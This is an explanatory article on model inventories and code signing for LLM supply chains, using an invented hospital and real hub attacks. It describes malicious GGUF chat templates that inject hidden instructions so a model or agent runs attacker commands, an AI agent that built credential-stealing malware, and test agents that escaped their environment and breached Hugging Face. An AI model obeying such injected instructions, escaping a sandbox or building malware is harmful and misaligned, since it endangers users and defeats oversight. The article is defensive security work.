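# Model inventories and code signing for LLM components

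## What is an LLM system made of, and what do inventories and signatures do?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. It is stored as a collection of files, and an organisation that runs an LLM has usually written very few of them. A *model inventory* is the organisation's record of every model it holds or runs, with the version, location, owner and approval status of each. *Model signing* applies code signing, an old practice in ordinary software, to an LLM's files. The publisher attaches a cryptographic signature, and whoever loads the files later can check that they still match what the publisher signed.

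LLM applications need inventories and signatures because their files pass from team to team, and each handover gives somebody a chance to swap or alter a file. Google's post launching the first stable version of an open-source model signing library describes three stages. One team trains a large general model, another tunes it for a particular task, and a third puts the result into an application. These teams may work for different companies, and they often share files through *model hubs*, public sites where anyone can download a model. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, counted 2,107,935 repositories on Hugging Face, the largest hub. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) considers tampering in transit to or from the hub, on the hub, and on the user's own storage.

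Suppose a hospital, invented for this example, uses an LLM to draft discharge letters. The doctors see one assistant, but it is made of several components from different sources. Hospital staff downloaded an open-weight base model (one whose developer publishes the weights) from a hub, along with the developer's tokenizer and chat template. The hospital's data team then trained an adapter on old discharge letters. A server runs all of this inside a serving container. Some doctors work on laptops that can't run the full model, so the IT department downloaded a 4-bit quantised copy for them, which a third party had made and uploaded.

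### The files a deployed LLM loads

An *artefact* is any file or bundle of files that an LLM system loads. The biggest are the weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. Google calls them "an uninspectable collection". Nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its weights file, so reading the file won't reveal that someone has swapped it. The weights come with a configuration file, a short text file that gives the number of layers, the longest input the model accepts and similar settings. The software needs this file to arrange the numbers correctly.

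The tokenizer cuts text into fragments called tokens and gives each one a number, because the model works on numbers. If someone reorders the tokenizer's list of tokens, the model receives different numbers for the same sentence.

The chat template is another component. An LLM continues a sequence of tokens, so the template, a small script, turns a conversation into such a sequence by wrapping each message in markers that show who is speaking. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which were built from the same base model but expect different markers. With the wrong ones, they would have "drastically worse performance". Every word a doctor types goes through this script before it reaches the model, so a person who edits the template can affect every letter without changing the model's weights.

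An *adapter* is a small set of extra weights that changes the behaviour of a base model when software loads the two together. The common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves each large weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with *W* + *BA*. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers, while two thin matrices of width 16 hold about 131,000 in total, less than one per cent as many. An adapter needs its base model to work, but its metadata may not identify that model exactly. ggml's *gguf.md*, the specification of a popular single-file format for models, still has a to-do note under LoRA that lists, among probably desirable features, metadata to match an adapter to one exact model "so that it can't be misapplied".

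A *quantised copy* stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision. A model with eight billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which a laptop can hold. Rounding changes the numbers, so the copy is a new file with different contents, and the person who made it may have no connection with the developer.

Some models also come with *custom loading code*. When researchers invent a new way for a model to keep track of word order, for example, existing software doesn't support it, so they ship Python files along with the weights. DeepSeek-R1 came with such a file. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of the Hugging Face repositories, 1.74% of the total, and 64.4% of those models were for text generation. The code runs with all the privileges of the user who loads the model, so Transformers, the Hugging Face library that many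 people use for loading models, runs it only if the user turns on a setting that declares trust in the repository.

The switch does not always keep refused code off a user's machine. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026) describes a flaw in versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 in which one loading function copied a repository's Python file to the user's disk before asking for consent, and left it there if the user declined. The library still did not run the file without permission.

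The last piece is the *serving container*, a package that holds the program that loads the model and answers requests, and the software libraries that program needs. It belongs on the list partly because it determines how the system reads every other file, though teams tend to think of it as infrastructure rather than part of the model.

### When a model file is also a program

Whether a file of weights is passive data, like a photograph, depends first on its format.

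Pickle is Python's general method for saving objects, and Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes it as the default for weights in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions for rebuilding an object, which a small interpreter executes in order. These instructions can import a function by name and call it with arguments from the file. A legitimate file uses them to reassemble the model's layers, but a malicious file can import the function that runs operating-system commands, so the attack happens during loading, before anyone has typed a prompt.

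Some popular new repositories still use pickle. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3%), and the most popular such model had 7.2 million monthly downloads. The sample leaves out older repositories, where pickle is probably more common.

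Safetensors is the main replacement. A safetensors file is a short header in JSON, a plain-text data format, followed by raw numbers. PyTorch's *Safetensors* states that it has "no executable content". Hugging Face designed the format and, with two partners, arranged an outside security audit. According to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, the auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run arbitrary code, though they found some imprecision in the specification.

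Quantised copies for laptops often use GGUF, the format that ggml specifies. It too stores the weights as data, but its designers wanted one file with everything in it, so a GGUF file can also carry the settings, the tokenizer and the chat template. The template is a script, so the file can contain more than data, though the script has a much narrower job than a pickle file's instructions.

Whether a model file is safe to load depends on the program that reads it as well as on its format. GitLab's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) describes a flaw in Transformers before version 5.3.0. An attacker could write a configuration file that made the library download and run code from the attacker's repository, even if the user had never enabled custom code. Whether such a file could harm the hospital depends on the version of Transformers in its container, so a list of model files that omits the container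 version cannot show whether those files are safe to load.

### Digests, signatures and references

A *digest* is a short, fixed-length value that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file. Digests are useful because changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different digest, a property that NIST, the US standards institute, includes in its glossary entry for *message digest*. With the common function SHA-256, a file that contains only the word "hello" has a digest that begins 2cf24dba. Capitalising the first letter changes one bit, and the new digest begins 185f8db3. Changing one bit of a 16-gigabyte weights file also produces a completely different digest. Finding two different files with the same digest is so hard that, in practice, equal digests mean equal files.

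A digest does not show who created it, however. An attacker who can replace a file on a web page can usually also replace the digest listed beside it, so that the two match.

A *digital signature* solves that problem with a pair of keys. The publisher signs with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. NIST's *digital signature* entry lists the benefits as proof of origin, data integrity and non-repudiation (the signer cannot later deny having signed), and nearly every definition there includes the condition "when properly implemented". The *signer identity* is the person, organisation or automated process that the checker traces the signature to.

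A model consists of many files, which the publisher can sign together. In the format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), the industry body behind the signing library, the publisher lists every file and its digest in a *manifest*, then signs the manifest. If someone alters the chat template, its digest will no longer match the manifest, and if they also alter the manifest to hide the change, the signature check will fail.

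*Provenance* is the record of where an artefact came from and how it was made. GGUF has fields for it, including the parent model, the original repository and the person who quantised the model. These are ordinary text fields, so the third party who made the hospital's laptop copy could have typed anything in them. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, proposes signing such statements so that a reader can at least tell who vouches for a model's origin and for each later transformation.

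People usually request a file by name. A repository's main branch is a *mutable reference*, meaning its owner can change the contents while the name stays the same. A hospital that loads "the main branch" on Monday and again on Friday may get two different models. *Pinning* means requesting an exact digest or revision instead, which fixes the contents, whether they are good or bad. Hugging Face recommends pinning in its security policy for Transformers to protect against later updates to a repository that ships custom code.

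An *AI bill of materials* is a machine-readable list of the components of one AI system or model. The hospital might have one for the letter-writing assistant and feed it into its inventory along with others. An *unapproved model* is one that the organisation has not authorised for the use in question. It need not be malicious; for example, a doctor might download a favourite chatbot model in good faith without getting it approved. A system *fails closed* if it refuses to load an artefact whenever a check fails or cannot finish.

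### Four separate questions

Someone at the hospital who asks whether the assistant is "verified" could mean any of four things: whether its bytes are unchanged (integrity), who published them (authenticity), whether they may run at the hospital (authorisation), or whether the assistant behaves well (safety). A behavioural test, in which people give the model sample inputs and judge its outputs, assesses only safety.

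| Question | Inventory | Signature | Behavioural test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Only if it holds digests and someone compares them | Yes, from the moment of signing | No |
| Authenticity | Holds a claim about the source | Yes, if the checker trusts the key or identity | No |
| Authorisation | Yes, if it is up to date | Not by itself | No |
| Safety | Can hold a test result | No | In part, for the inputs people tried |

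A hospital still needs a record of the models it has approved, even if it signs only those models with its own key. Signing this way is sensible, because a valid hospital signature then amounts to permission. But somebody has to decide what to sign and keep track of those decisions, and if the hospital withdraws its approval next year, the old signature remains mathematically valid. Models signed by outside publishers also require a list, in this case of trusted signers. According to the documentation for the signing library, *model-signing 1.1.1*, users should check that a signature comes from a "known or trusted identity", but the mathematics cannot determine which identities to trust. CoSAI deliberately leaves that choice to the consumer of the model.

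The hospital could also take the opposite shortcut and put digests in the inventory but skip signatures. This works well for detecting files that change after the hospital records them, but it doesn't catch a file that was tampered with before it arrived. The hospital would record the tampered file's digest as approved, and every later check would pass.

Neither an inventory nor a signature shows that a model is safe. In arguing for signing, Google assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure, because a sabotaged model can still carry a valid signature. Testing helps, but it can miss the backdoors Google also mentions. These are hidden behaviours that appear only on specific inputs, so a tester who never tries those inputs will see a normal model. A test result also applies only to the exact files tested.

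For the laptop copy, the answers can differ widely. If its maker signed it, the hospital can establish that the bytes came from this maker and haven't changed since the signing. The base developer's signature can't verify this copy, because quantising changed the weights and therefore the digest. Whether the hospital approved the copy depends on whether someone entered it in the inventory separately from the original. If the clinicians ran their tests on the server version, the copy that doctors carry around the wards is still untested.

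## How does a gap in the inventory let a tampered or unapproved model run?

If nobody entered the laptop copy in the hospital's inventory, this does no harm at first, since the file is the one the IT department meant to download and the letters come out fine. The gap starts to matter when the file changes, the hospital changes its mind about it, or security researchers learn something new about it. Staff then need information that only the missing entry would have held.

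### From a missing entry to a running model

Suppose an attacker gets into the shared folder that the IT department uses to set up laptops and replaces the quantised copy with a tampered file of the same name. The next laptop receives the tampered file. No program can check the file's digest against the approved one because nobody recorded it, and most software for running models will load the file anyway. The tampered model runs because the inventory entry is missing and the software accepts files that have no entry. If the software rejected them, a doctor would see an error message and ring the helpdesk, and the hospital would learn about the gap.

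A signature from the copy's maker would help only if someone had configured the software to expect it on that file, since the attacker could otherwise delete it. Someone also has to record which signature to expect.

The file also has no owner, so nobody is responsible for checking it. Its modification date is now in March, months after the download. An owner who knew that nobody had planned a replacement might have found this odd.

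In April the hospital decides that 4-bit models may no longer draft letters. The IT department looks up the affected models in the inventory, changes their status and switches them off. The laptop copy isn't in the inventory, so the department misses it and doctors go on using it.

In May a researcher publishes a flaw in the program that reads GGUF files. The security team searches the inventory, finds no entries for the laptops and closes the ticket. An incomplete inventory is arguably worse than none, because a team without one would know it had to check the laptops.

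In June a patient receives a letter with the wrong dose. Investigators have to work out from the machines themselves which model file produced it, how long that file had been in use, and which other laptops have it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) similarly warns that without provenance records, corrupted models can enter production unnoticed and incident response takes longer. It also warns that insiders with access to storage can alter models and leave few traces. A digest that someone recorded before the change, in a place the insider can't edit, would be one such trace.

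The missing digest and approval let the wrong model start. The lack of an owner, the missed alert and the slow investigation keep it running longer, and how long it runs may matter more to the patients than the fact that it started.

A gap can also sit inside an entry that looks complete. If the inventory has one line for the letter-writing assistant, and that line identifies only the base model, then the adapter, tokenizer and template are all unrecorded. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* includes a case of this kind, in which a malicious LoRA adapter compromises a sound base model. (OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publishes widely used lists of security risks.)

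### Three kinds of unauthorised use

People use "unauthorised" for three different events, and an inventory helps with each in a different way.

Hospital staff might run a model that nobody approved, such as a doctor's favourite chatbot model on a ward laptop. The file is most likely genuine, so the hospital can detect the problem only by checking its own records.

An attacker can replace a model the hospital approved with a different file that runs under the same name. The inventory helps if it holds the approved file's digest and a program compares that digest with the running file's.

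An outsider can use or copy the hospital's own model through a forgotten server or storage folder. The hospital approved the model and nobody has altered it, so every check on the file passes, but those checks don't detect unauthorized use or copying. An inventory that lists each model's locations lets staff find the forgotten server and shut it down. Keeping a determined thief away from the weights takes other controls, such as encryption and access limits.

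These can overlap, because an outsider who finds an open server can also install a model on it, leaving the hospital with an unapproved model that no employee chose.

### How much a partial inventory leaves open

Suppose the hospital has 40 artefacts that some machine could load (these figures are invented). The inventory lists 34 of them, and load-time checks cover 30 of those 34. That leaves ten unchecked artefacts, of which six are missing from the inventory and four are listed but not checked. If one of the 40 is replaced at random, as might happen if malware overwrote the first model file it found, the chance that it is an unchecked artefact is 10/40, or 25%.

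An attacker who can choose needs only one open artefact. The assumption is that the attacker can reach it, meaning that they can write to the folder or repository that holds it, and can find out that nothing checks it. Most intruders can reach some files and not others. If *u* of the 40 artefacts are open, and an attacker can reach *r* of them, the chance that at least one of those *r* is open is

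1 − C(40 − *u*, *r*) / C(40, *r*)

where C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* things from *n*. This treats the attacker's reach as unrelated to which artefacts have checks.

| Artefacts the attacker can reach | 10 open | 6 open | 1 open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 15% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 78% | 58% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 96% | 85% | 25% |
| 40 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The column with six open artefacts shows the result if the hospital adds checks for the four it has already recorded. Adding them takes little effort and is worth doing, but an intruder who can reach ten artefacts still finds an open one 85% of the time. An intruder who can write to every artefact will always find an open one until all of them have checks.

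The formula probably understates the hospital's risk. Unrecorded files tend to be in unguarded places, so an intruder is more likely to reach them than recorded ones. The formula also treats all artefacts alike, although a tampered chat template on the main server would affect far more letters than a tampered file on one laptop.

The hospital also can't work out its own coverage from the inventory. It knows of 34 artefacts and checks 30, so it would report 88%. The true figure is 75%, because six files are missing from the inventory, and someone has to search the machines to find them.

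### What OWASP and RAND recommend

In the supply chain entry of its 2025 list, OWASP recommends keeping an up-to-date, accurate and signed inventory of components, partly so that teams hear quickly about new flaws. The inventory takes the form of a software bill of materials (the list of parts that software suppliers already use). In a separate item, OWASP recommends checking third-party models with signatures and file hashes "to compensate for the lack of strong model provenance". A model's documentation doesn't guarantee where the model came from, because an attacker can take over a supplier's account or create one that looks similar. OWASP (2026) published a new edition in August, and supply chain risk fell from third to fourth in the ranking, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

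The American research institute RAND gives organisations similar advice on reducing the risks to their AI systems in *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026). A RAND table of controls for model weights lists the threats each control should reduce. Control MW.ISM-2, a central inventory of production models "with governance and access control", should reduce poor inventory management, model theft and supply chain attack. Control MW.DIDV-2, the use of hashes, checksums and digital signatures to verify weights, should reduce supply chain weaknesses and attacks, poisoning and manipulation of the model.

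Supply chain attacks are the only threat that RAND links to both the inventory and signatures. Of the two tools, it links only the inventory to theft and only signatures to manipulation. This fits the idea that the tools do different jobs, but it shows only how RAND's experts sorted the threats.

The word "production" weakens the RAND control because it excludes a test server that a data scientist set up for a week and, some would argue, a model on a laptop. Unrecorded models are most likely to sit in those places. Another row of the same table tells organisations to store weights on secure servers and not on local devices. A hospital that followed it would have no laptop copies to forget, but doctors who wanted a model that works on the ward might then install their own.

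OWASP's entry and RAND's table are recommendations from people who know the field, and the reasons behind them are sensible. But neither reports a measured effect, for example from a comparison of organisations with and without an inventory, so a hospital can't use them to work out how much risk an inventory would remove.

### How many model servers can strangers reach?

Forgotten servers are the part of the problem that researchers can count from outside. Most counts cover Ollama, a popular free program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware. Ollama answers requests over a network port and has no built-in password. An ordinary installation accepts requests only from the same computer, but the standard instructions for running it in a container open it to the network, and many tutorials tell users to do the same. Anyone who can reach an open Ollama server can list its models,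 chat with them, delete them or install new ones.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the public IPv4 address space for such servers every day for a year. They found 10,473 on the first day, in February 2025, and 16,059 on the last. They saw 152,137 different addresses over the year, of which 26.4% appeared on only one day and 10.3% on 90 days or more. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the scanning company Censys, found a similar total of 175,108 hosts over 293 days, with a persistent core of about 23,000.

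In *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2026) counted 320,102 public LLM services in April 2025, of which 155,423 were Ollama servers. They searched FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, for the distinctive signs of 15 programs, and their own manual check found that 2.8% of the results were wrong. However, Xu and colleagues never saw more than 16,821 Ollama servers in a day during the same month.

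Part of the difference arises because Xu and colleagues scanned only Ollama's default port, where Hou and colleagues found just 32,355 of their Ollama services. A search engine's index may also include machines that have since gone offline. Some "servers" are probably decoys. Censys' *Ollama Drama* reports that over half of the hosts with an open Ollama instance were in one Amazon network, and that many looked like traps for attackers. Amazon accounts for only 1.87% of the observations in Xu and colleagues' data, so decoys probably inflate their count less. The 320,102 figure also includes 24,531 installations of Jupyter Notebook, a general programming tool that may have nothing to do with LLMs. For Ollama, an estimate in the low tens of thousands on any given day seems safer.

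None of this shows that an exposed server is missing from anybody's inventory. A university might run a public server on purpose and have it recorded, and many of these machines belong to hobbyists, who have no inventory. Using one classification, SentinelLABS found that 56% of the hosts were on consumer and other fixed-line telecom networks. It could not identify the network type of another 19%, so an outsider who wanted to warn the owner would often not know whom to contact.

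Better evidence of neglect comes from what happens after a flaw becomes public. Xu and colleagues picked five Ollama flaws and followed the addresses running versions older than the fix. By the end of the year, between 0.43% and 2.90% of them had upgraded, depending on the flaw, and between 30% and 65% had disappeared. Even excluding those that disappeared, the upgrade rate could not have been above about 8% for any of the five flaws. The most common version over the year was 0.1.33, a 2024 release from just before the fix for a flaw that let attackers run their own code on the server.

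These figures may overstate the neglect. A server that was upgraded and moved to a new address counts as a disappearance, and some of the servers running old versions could be decoys set up to look vulnerable. Even so, the pattern fits what we would expect if many of these servers had no owner to receive an alert. It would also fit if some owners knew about their servers but didn't bother to update them.

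Strangers find exposed model servers. Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, put four fake Ollama servers online for 84 days, up to 20 September 2026, and recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. Nearly four in five requests were for the server's version or information about its models. An outsider can therefore get a list of the models on an exposed server, which the organisation that runs it may not have.

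Far fewer visitors tried to change anything. Elzer and colleagues counted 3,983 attempts to download, create, upload or delete models, of which 3,832 were downloads from 45 addresses. Some of the downloads were of models whose makers had removed the tendency to refuse harmful requests, which suggests that the visitors wanted to run them on somebody else's hardware. In 29 cases, the visitor attempted substitution by trying to create a model under the name of an existing official one. That is roughly one attempt for every 12 days that a decoy was online. The rate is rough because all the creation requests came from 16 addresses, and some of the 29 visitors may have been testing whether the server would allow it. The decoys had no real model behind them, so the study can't show how often such an attempt would succeed.

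On a real server, staff might not notice a successful model swap, because they would keep requesting the model by its usual name. Six of the ten most common model names in Xu and colleagues' data end in "latest", a mutable reference. An Ollama server does report each model's digest and modification date along with its name, as Hou and colleagues show in an example. Anyone who requested these details could see evidence of the swap, but they wouldn't recognize it unless they knew what the digest should be.

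Scans from outside also miss everything behind a firewall, including the chatbot model on the doctor's laptop, so they reveal very little about how often staff run unapproved models. To find out, a hospital has to search its own machines and compare the results with its list of approved models.

### The objection that a list blocks nothing

A sceptical IT manager could fairly say that an inventory is only a record and can't stop a file from loading. The hospital recorded four artefacts that it doesn't check, and a tampered version of any of them would run as freely as an unrecorded file. The manager might also propose skipping the inventory and having every laptop load only files that carry the hospital's own signature. That rule would stop both the tampered quantised copy and the doctor's favourite model without checking an inventory.

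This argument is mostly right for machines that enforce the rule, but some machines don't. The test server that a data scientist started from a tutorial doesn't check for the hospital's signature, so it will load any model it is given. To find that server, the hospital has to scan its own network. Suppose the scan turns up nine model servers. Without a list, someone has to trace all nine and ask around about each. With one, they can see that seven are expected and investigate only the other two. The security team also searches the list when a flaw is disclosed, because a file with a valid hospital signature can still have a flaw.

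The manager is right that the inventory needs a check behind it, but wrong to think the check can replace it. Connecting the two does create a new risk for a hospital, because the inventory becomes worth attacking. Someone who can edit it can replace an approved digest with the digest of a tampered file, and the laptops will then load the tampered file and reject the genuine one. This is a good reason to sign the inventory, as OWASP asks, and to control who has access to it, as RAND asks.

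## What have real attacks through model hubs exploited?

Researchers have documented several attacks on people who download models from Hugging Face, and some flaws that attackers may never have used. In most of these cases, someone trusted a name and the attacker controlled what it referred to.

Whether an inventory, a pinned digest or a signature check would have helped depends on how strictly the hospital applies it, so we assume a fairly strict version of each. Machines load only models with an approved inventory entry. Somebody recorded the model's digest before the attack, and a program checks the model against it at every load. The signature check accepts only signers on the hospital's own list. The researchers who investigated the attacks didn't test these controls against them, so we infer the verdicts here from how each attack worked.

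### A copied page and a script to run by hand

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and redacts personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). A hospital might use it to remove patients' names from old discharge letters before training a model on them.

On 7 May, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter was at the top of Hugging Face's trending list. It had no connection to OpenAI, but according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), its owner had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. The only difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script by hand.

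On a Windows machine the script printed fake training output, then fetched further instructions from a public text-sharing site and installed a program that steals saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS the attack failed silently. The attacker named the function that fetched the instructions as though it verified checksums, so a user skimming the code might have mistaken it for a safety check.

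The repository showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. The likes support this, because 657 of the 667 accounts had names in one of two machine-made patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. Even an accurate download count wouldn't show how many people the attack harmed, because the files did nothing until somebody ran the script.

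HiddenLayer also found six repositories with nearly the same script, all uploaded under another account on 24 April. They were named after well-known model families such as Qwen and DeepSeek, and five of the six advertised GGUF files. The hospital's IT department was looking for this kind of file when it needed a copy for the laptops.

None of the three controls would reliably have stopped the attack, because they act when a program loads a model. The attack took effect earlier, when a user typed a command and the computer ran it with that user's privileges. Pinning the repository wouldn't have kept the attacker's instructions from changing either, because they were on another website, where the attacker could replace them without touching a file on the hub.

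If OpenAI had signed the real release, a careful user could have checked for its signature before running anything. But the victims were following the attacker's page, and the attacker had no reason to suggest this check. An inventory could help indirectly, because fewer staff would have a reason to browse the hub if they got their models from a store that the hospital runs. To block the script itself, the hospital would have to restrict which programs staff can run, which is a job for ordinary IT security.

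### Fake models that run code when they load

A similar trick did go through the model loader. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises an investigation by the software security company JFrog. On 24 November a new account published "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", which looked like an adapted version of one of Meta's small Llama models. It contained code for stealing credentials where the weights should have been.

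In one attack, the model's configuration file pointed the loader to the attacker's Python code, which would run if the user had turned on the setting that trusts custom code. The attacker had also put the code into two pickle files, in case the user loaded those instead. PyTorch 2.6 and later versions block such pickle files by default.

JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built and uploaded the model, though it couldn't identify the person directing the agent. The agent tested the attack on its own machine and so posted its own passwords to the hub. Five hours later, the same account published another fake model with no weights, and Hugging Face displayed no warning about it. This fake contained no pickle file, so a scanner that looks for dangerous pickle files would not have flagged it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories that day, and JFrog knew of no victim other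 than the agent.

An enforced inventory would have made the loader refuse the model, even if the user trusted the name, because nobody at the hospital had approved it. A signature check would also have rejected it, because a day-old account wouldn't be on the list of trusted signers. A pinned digest would not have helped with a first download.

### Abandoned account names

A user who types the right name can still get the wrong model. A model's address on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Palo Alto Networks' threat research team Unit 42, found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that when an owner deleted an account, its name became available again. Anyone could then register the name and upload a different model to the old address.

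If the owner deletes the account, programs that request its models get an error, so their users learn that something has changed. The danger is harder to notice if the owner first transfers the models to another account, as might happen when one company buys another. Hugging Face then forwards requests from the old address to the new one, so the programs keep working and nobody has a reason to correct the address in their code. Once an attacker registers the old account name and uploads a model with the old model name, the forwarding stops, and the next request fetches the attacker's model.

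Saraf and Balassiano tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that let customers deploy models from Hugging Face. Both offered models whose owners had deleted their accounts. For each service, the researchers registered one of the abandoned account names and uploaded a model that opened a connection back to them. They got into a container with limited access on Vertex AI, and on Azure they gained the permissions of the machine that served the model, which gave them initial access to the customer's cloud environment.

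The researchers then searched GitHub and found thousands of projects that referred to models at addresses an attacker could claim. They don't report any victims, so this shows only what an attacker could do. They told Google about the problem in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose owners have disappeared and blocks customers from deploying them.

An inventory that held only the model's name would not have helped the hospital, because the attacker's model would have arrived under an approved name from an approved account. Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning the model to a specific revision, which works much better because the attacker's new repository doesn't contain that revision, so the download fails. They also recommend keeping copies of important models in storage that the organisation controls, so that loading them no longer depends on the original address.

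A signature check would also have worked if the hospital required the original publisher's key, but not if it accepted any signature traced to the account name, which the attacker now owns.

If a model inventory records where each model came from, someone can search it for addresses whose owners have gone. The search must also cover code, because Saraf and Balassiano found reusable addresses in default settings, documentation and example notebooks, where few people would think a model is in use.

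### A template that changed after upload

Sometimes a repository's contents change while its address and owner stay the same. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two attackers, which together had 2,428 downloads by the next day.

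The attacker behind the larger campaign, Mir2k, had published two "uncensored" models, altered to no longer refuse requests. A GGUF file lists where each block of weights begins and ends, and the program that loads it ignores anything after the last block. Mir2k had used this space to hide a Windows program that gives an outsider control of the machine. At first the hidden program had no way to start, and the models worked normally.

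Then, on 26 November, Mir2k rewrote the chat templates of both models. In each conversation, the new template inserted an instruction that the user couldn't see, telling the model to begin its answers with a particular command. Anyone who copied and ran that command would start the hidden program.

The other attacker targeted AI agents that can run commands on a user's computer. When the user's message contained a certain phrase, the template added a fake instruction to download and run a script, which the agent could follow without a person copying anything.

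The word "victims" in Düzgün's title overstates the evidence. As Düzgün points out, Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model also had to run the command before anything happened. People who downloaded one before 26 November had only the old template unless their software later fetched the new one.

The figures also come from a single researcher, whose post presents a tool for detecting such files, so they need independent confirmation. The scan covered models that were still online and would have missed any that Hugging Face had already removed. If the count is right, about one repository in 655,000 was malicious in this way. That is very rare, but people don't pick models at random. For instance, some visitors to the decoy Ollama servers in the previous section specifically downloaded uncensored models.

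Suppose the hospital's IT department had downloaded one of the Mir2k models the day before the change, found nothing odd in its answers, and entered it in the inventory with its digest. The template is part of the GGUF file, so the new template changed the digest. A laptop that fetched the model a week later would not have loaded it. Without the pinned digest, laptops that requested the main branch, whose contents can change, would have loaded the new template under the approved name.

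However, the approved file already contained the hidden program. Even with the pin, every laptop would have had that file, and its digest would have matched the inventory.

Mir2k could have signed both versions, and both signatures would have been valid. A signature would have helped only if the hospital had left Mir2k off its list of trusted signers, or had signed the tested file with its own key and accepted nothing else.

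The safetensors file format would have solved half of the problem. Its parser rejects files with extra data at the end, according to Düzgün, so Mir2k couldn't have hidden the program there. But safetensors models also have chat templates, stored in a separate file, and an attacker can rewrite those in the same way.

### A safety check that looked at different files

A change to a repository can do harm even if it lasts less than a second. Diffusers is a Hugging Face library for loading models that generate images, video and audio. Like Transformers, it is supposed to refuse a repository's custom code unless the user has agreed to run it. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) showed that a malicious repository could get around this safeguard.

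The library first downloaded only the configuration file and checked whether it called for custom code. If it didn't, the library requested the rest of the repository separately, read the configuration again from the new download, and ran any code it pointed to without repeating the check. Unless the user had pinned a revision, each request returned the current contents of the main branch. A repository owner who changed the configuration between the two requests could therefore run code on the user's machine without consent.

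The gap lasted about 0.3 seconds in Zaban and Shani's tests. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2446* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, gives about 0.5 seconds. Hitting one chosen victim would be nearly impossible, but the owner of a popular repository could make the change repeatedly and wait for someone to fall into the gap. If *D* people a day download the model for the first time, spread evenly over the day's 86,400 seconds, and the gap lasts *w* seconds, then each change catches on average

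*D* × *w* / 86,400

people. With an invented figure of 100,000 first downloads a day and a gap of 0.3 seconds, this comes to about 0.35, so three changes a day would catch roughly one person. A repository with 1,000 downloads a day would need about 290 changes to do the same. Users who already had all the files on their machines were safe, because the library didn't send the second request.

Zaban and Shani also describe four related flaws. In one, the check and the loader used different rules to recognise custom code, so a file with an unusual name passed the check and ran. Another researcher had reported the other three, which involved code from a second repository or models in a local folder. The check never ran for local models because the developers had put it inside the download step.

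Diffusers gets about seven million downloads a month, so the flaws could have affected many machines, but the download count doesn't measure harm. A CISA assessment included in GCVE (2026), another database of flaws, lists only a proof of concept for the timing flaw. CISA is the US cybersecurity agency. Hugging Face fixed all five flaws in version 0.38.0, released on 30 April 2026, six weeks after Zaban and Shani reported two of them.

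The hospital's letter-writing assistant doesn't use Diffusers, but Zaban and Shani found a similar problem in Transformers that affects users who have already agreed to run a repository's custom code. Some loading functions fetched the code in a later request without pinning the revision, so the code that ran could be newer than the version the user had agreed to. The library printed a warning but still ran the code. An attacker who took over a trusted repository could use this against people who had read the original code and found it harmless.

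Pinning to an exact commit (a saved version of the repository) closes the timing gap in Diffusers, according to OSV, because both requests then return the same files. Pinning does not protect against the file with the unusual name, which could already have been in the pinned version. A signature would not help either if the publisher put the file there and then signed everything.

The hospital could also download the repository, verify it, and load it from a local folder. This avoids the timing gap, but old versions of the library had flaws that skipped the check for local folders. Fixing those flaws required upgrading the library, and the security team could use the inventory to find which containers still had a version older than 0.38.0.

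### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

In all these attacks, the hub worked as designed. In July 2026, however, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. An attacker with enough control over a hub could replace a model without changing its address or owner, so it matters whether the agents altered any hosted models, or could have.

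Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host on the site). It also says that the company verified its own container images and packages as clean. Both findings are reassuring, but the first is weaker. Checking a limited set of one's own packages is presumably easier than checking millions of models that other people uploaded.

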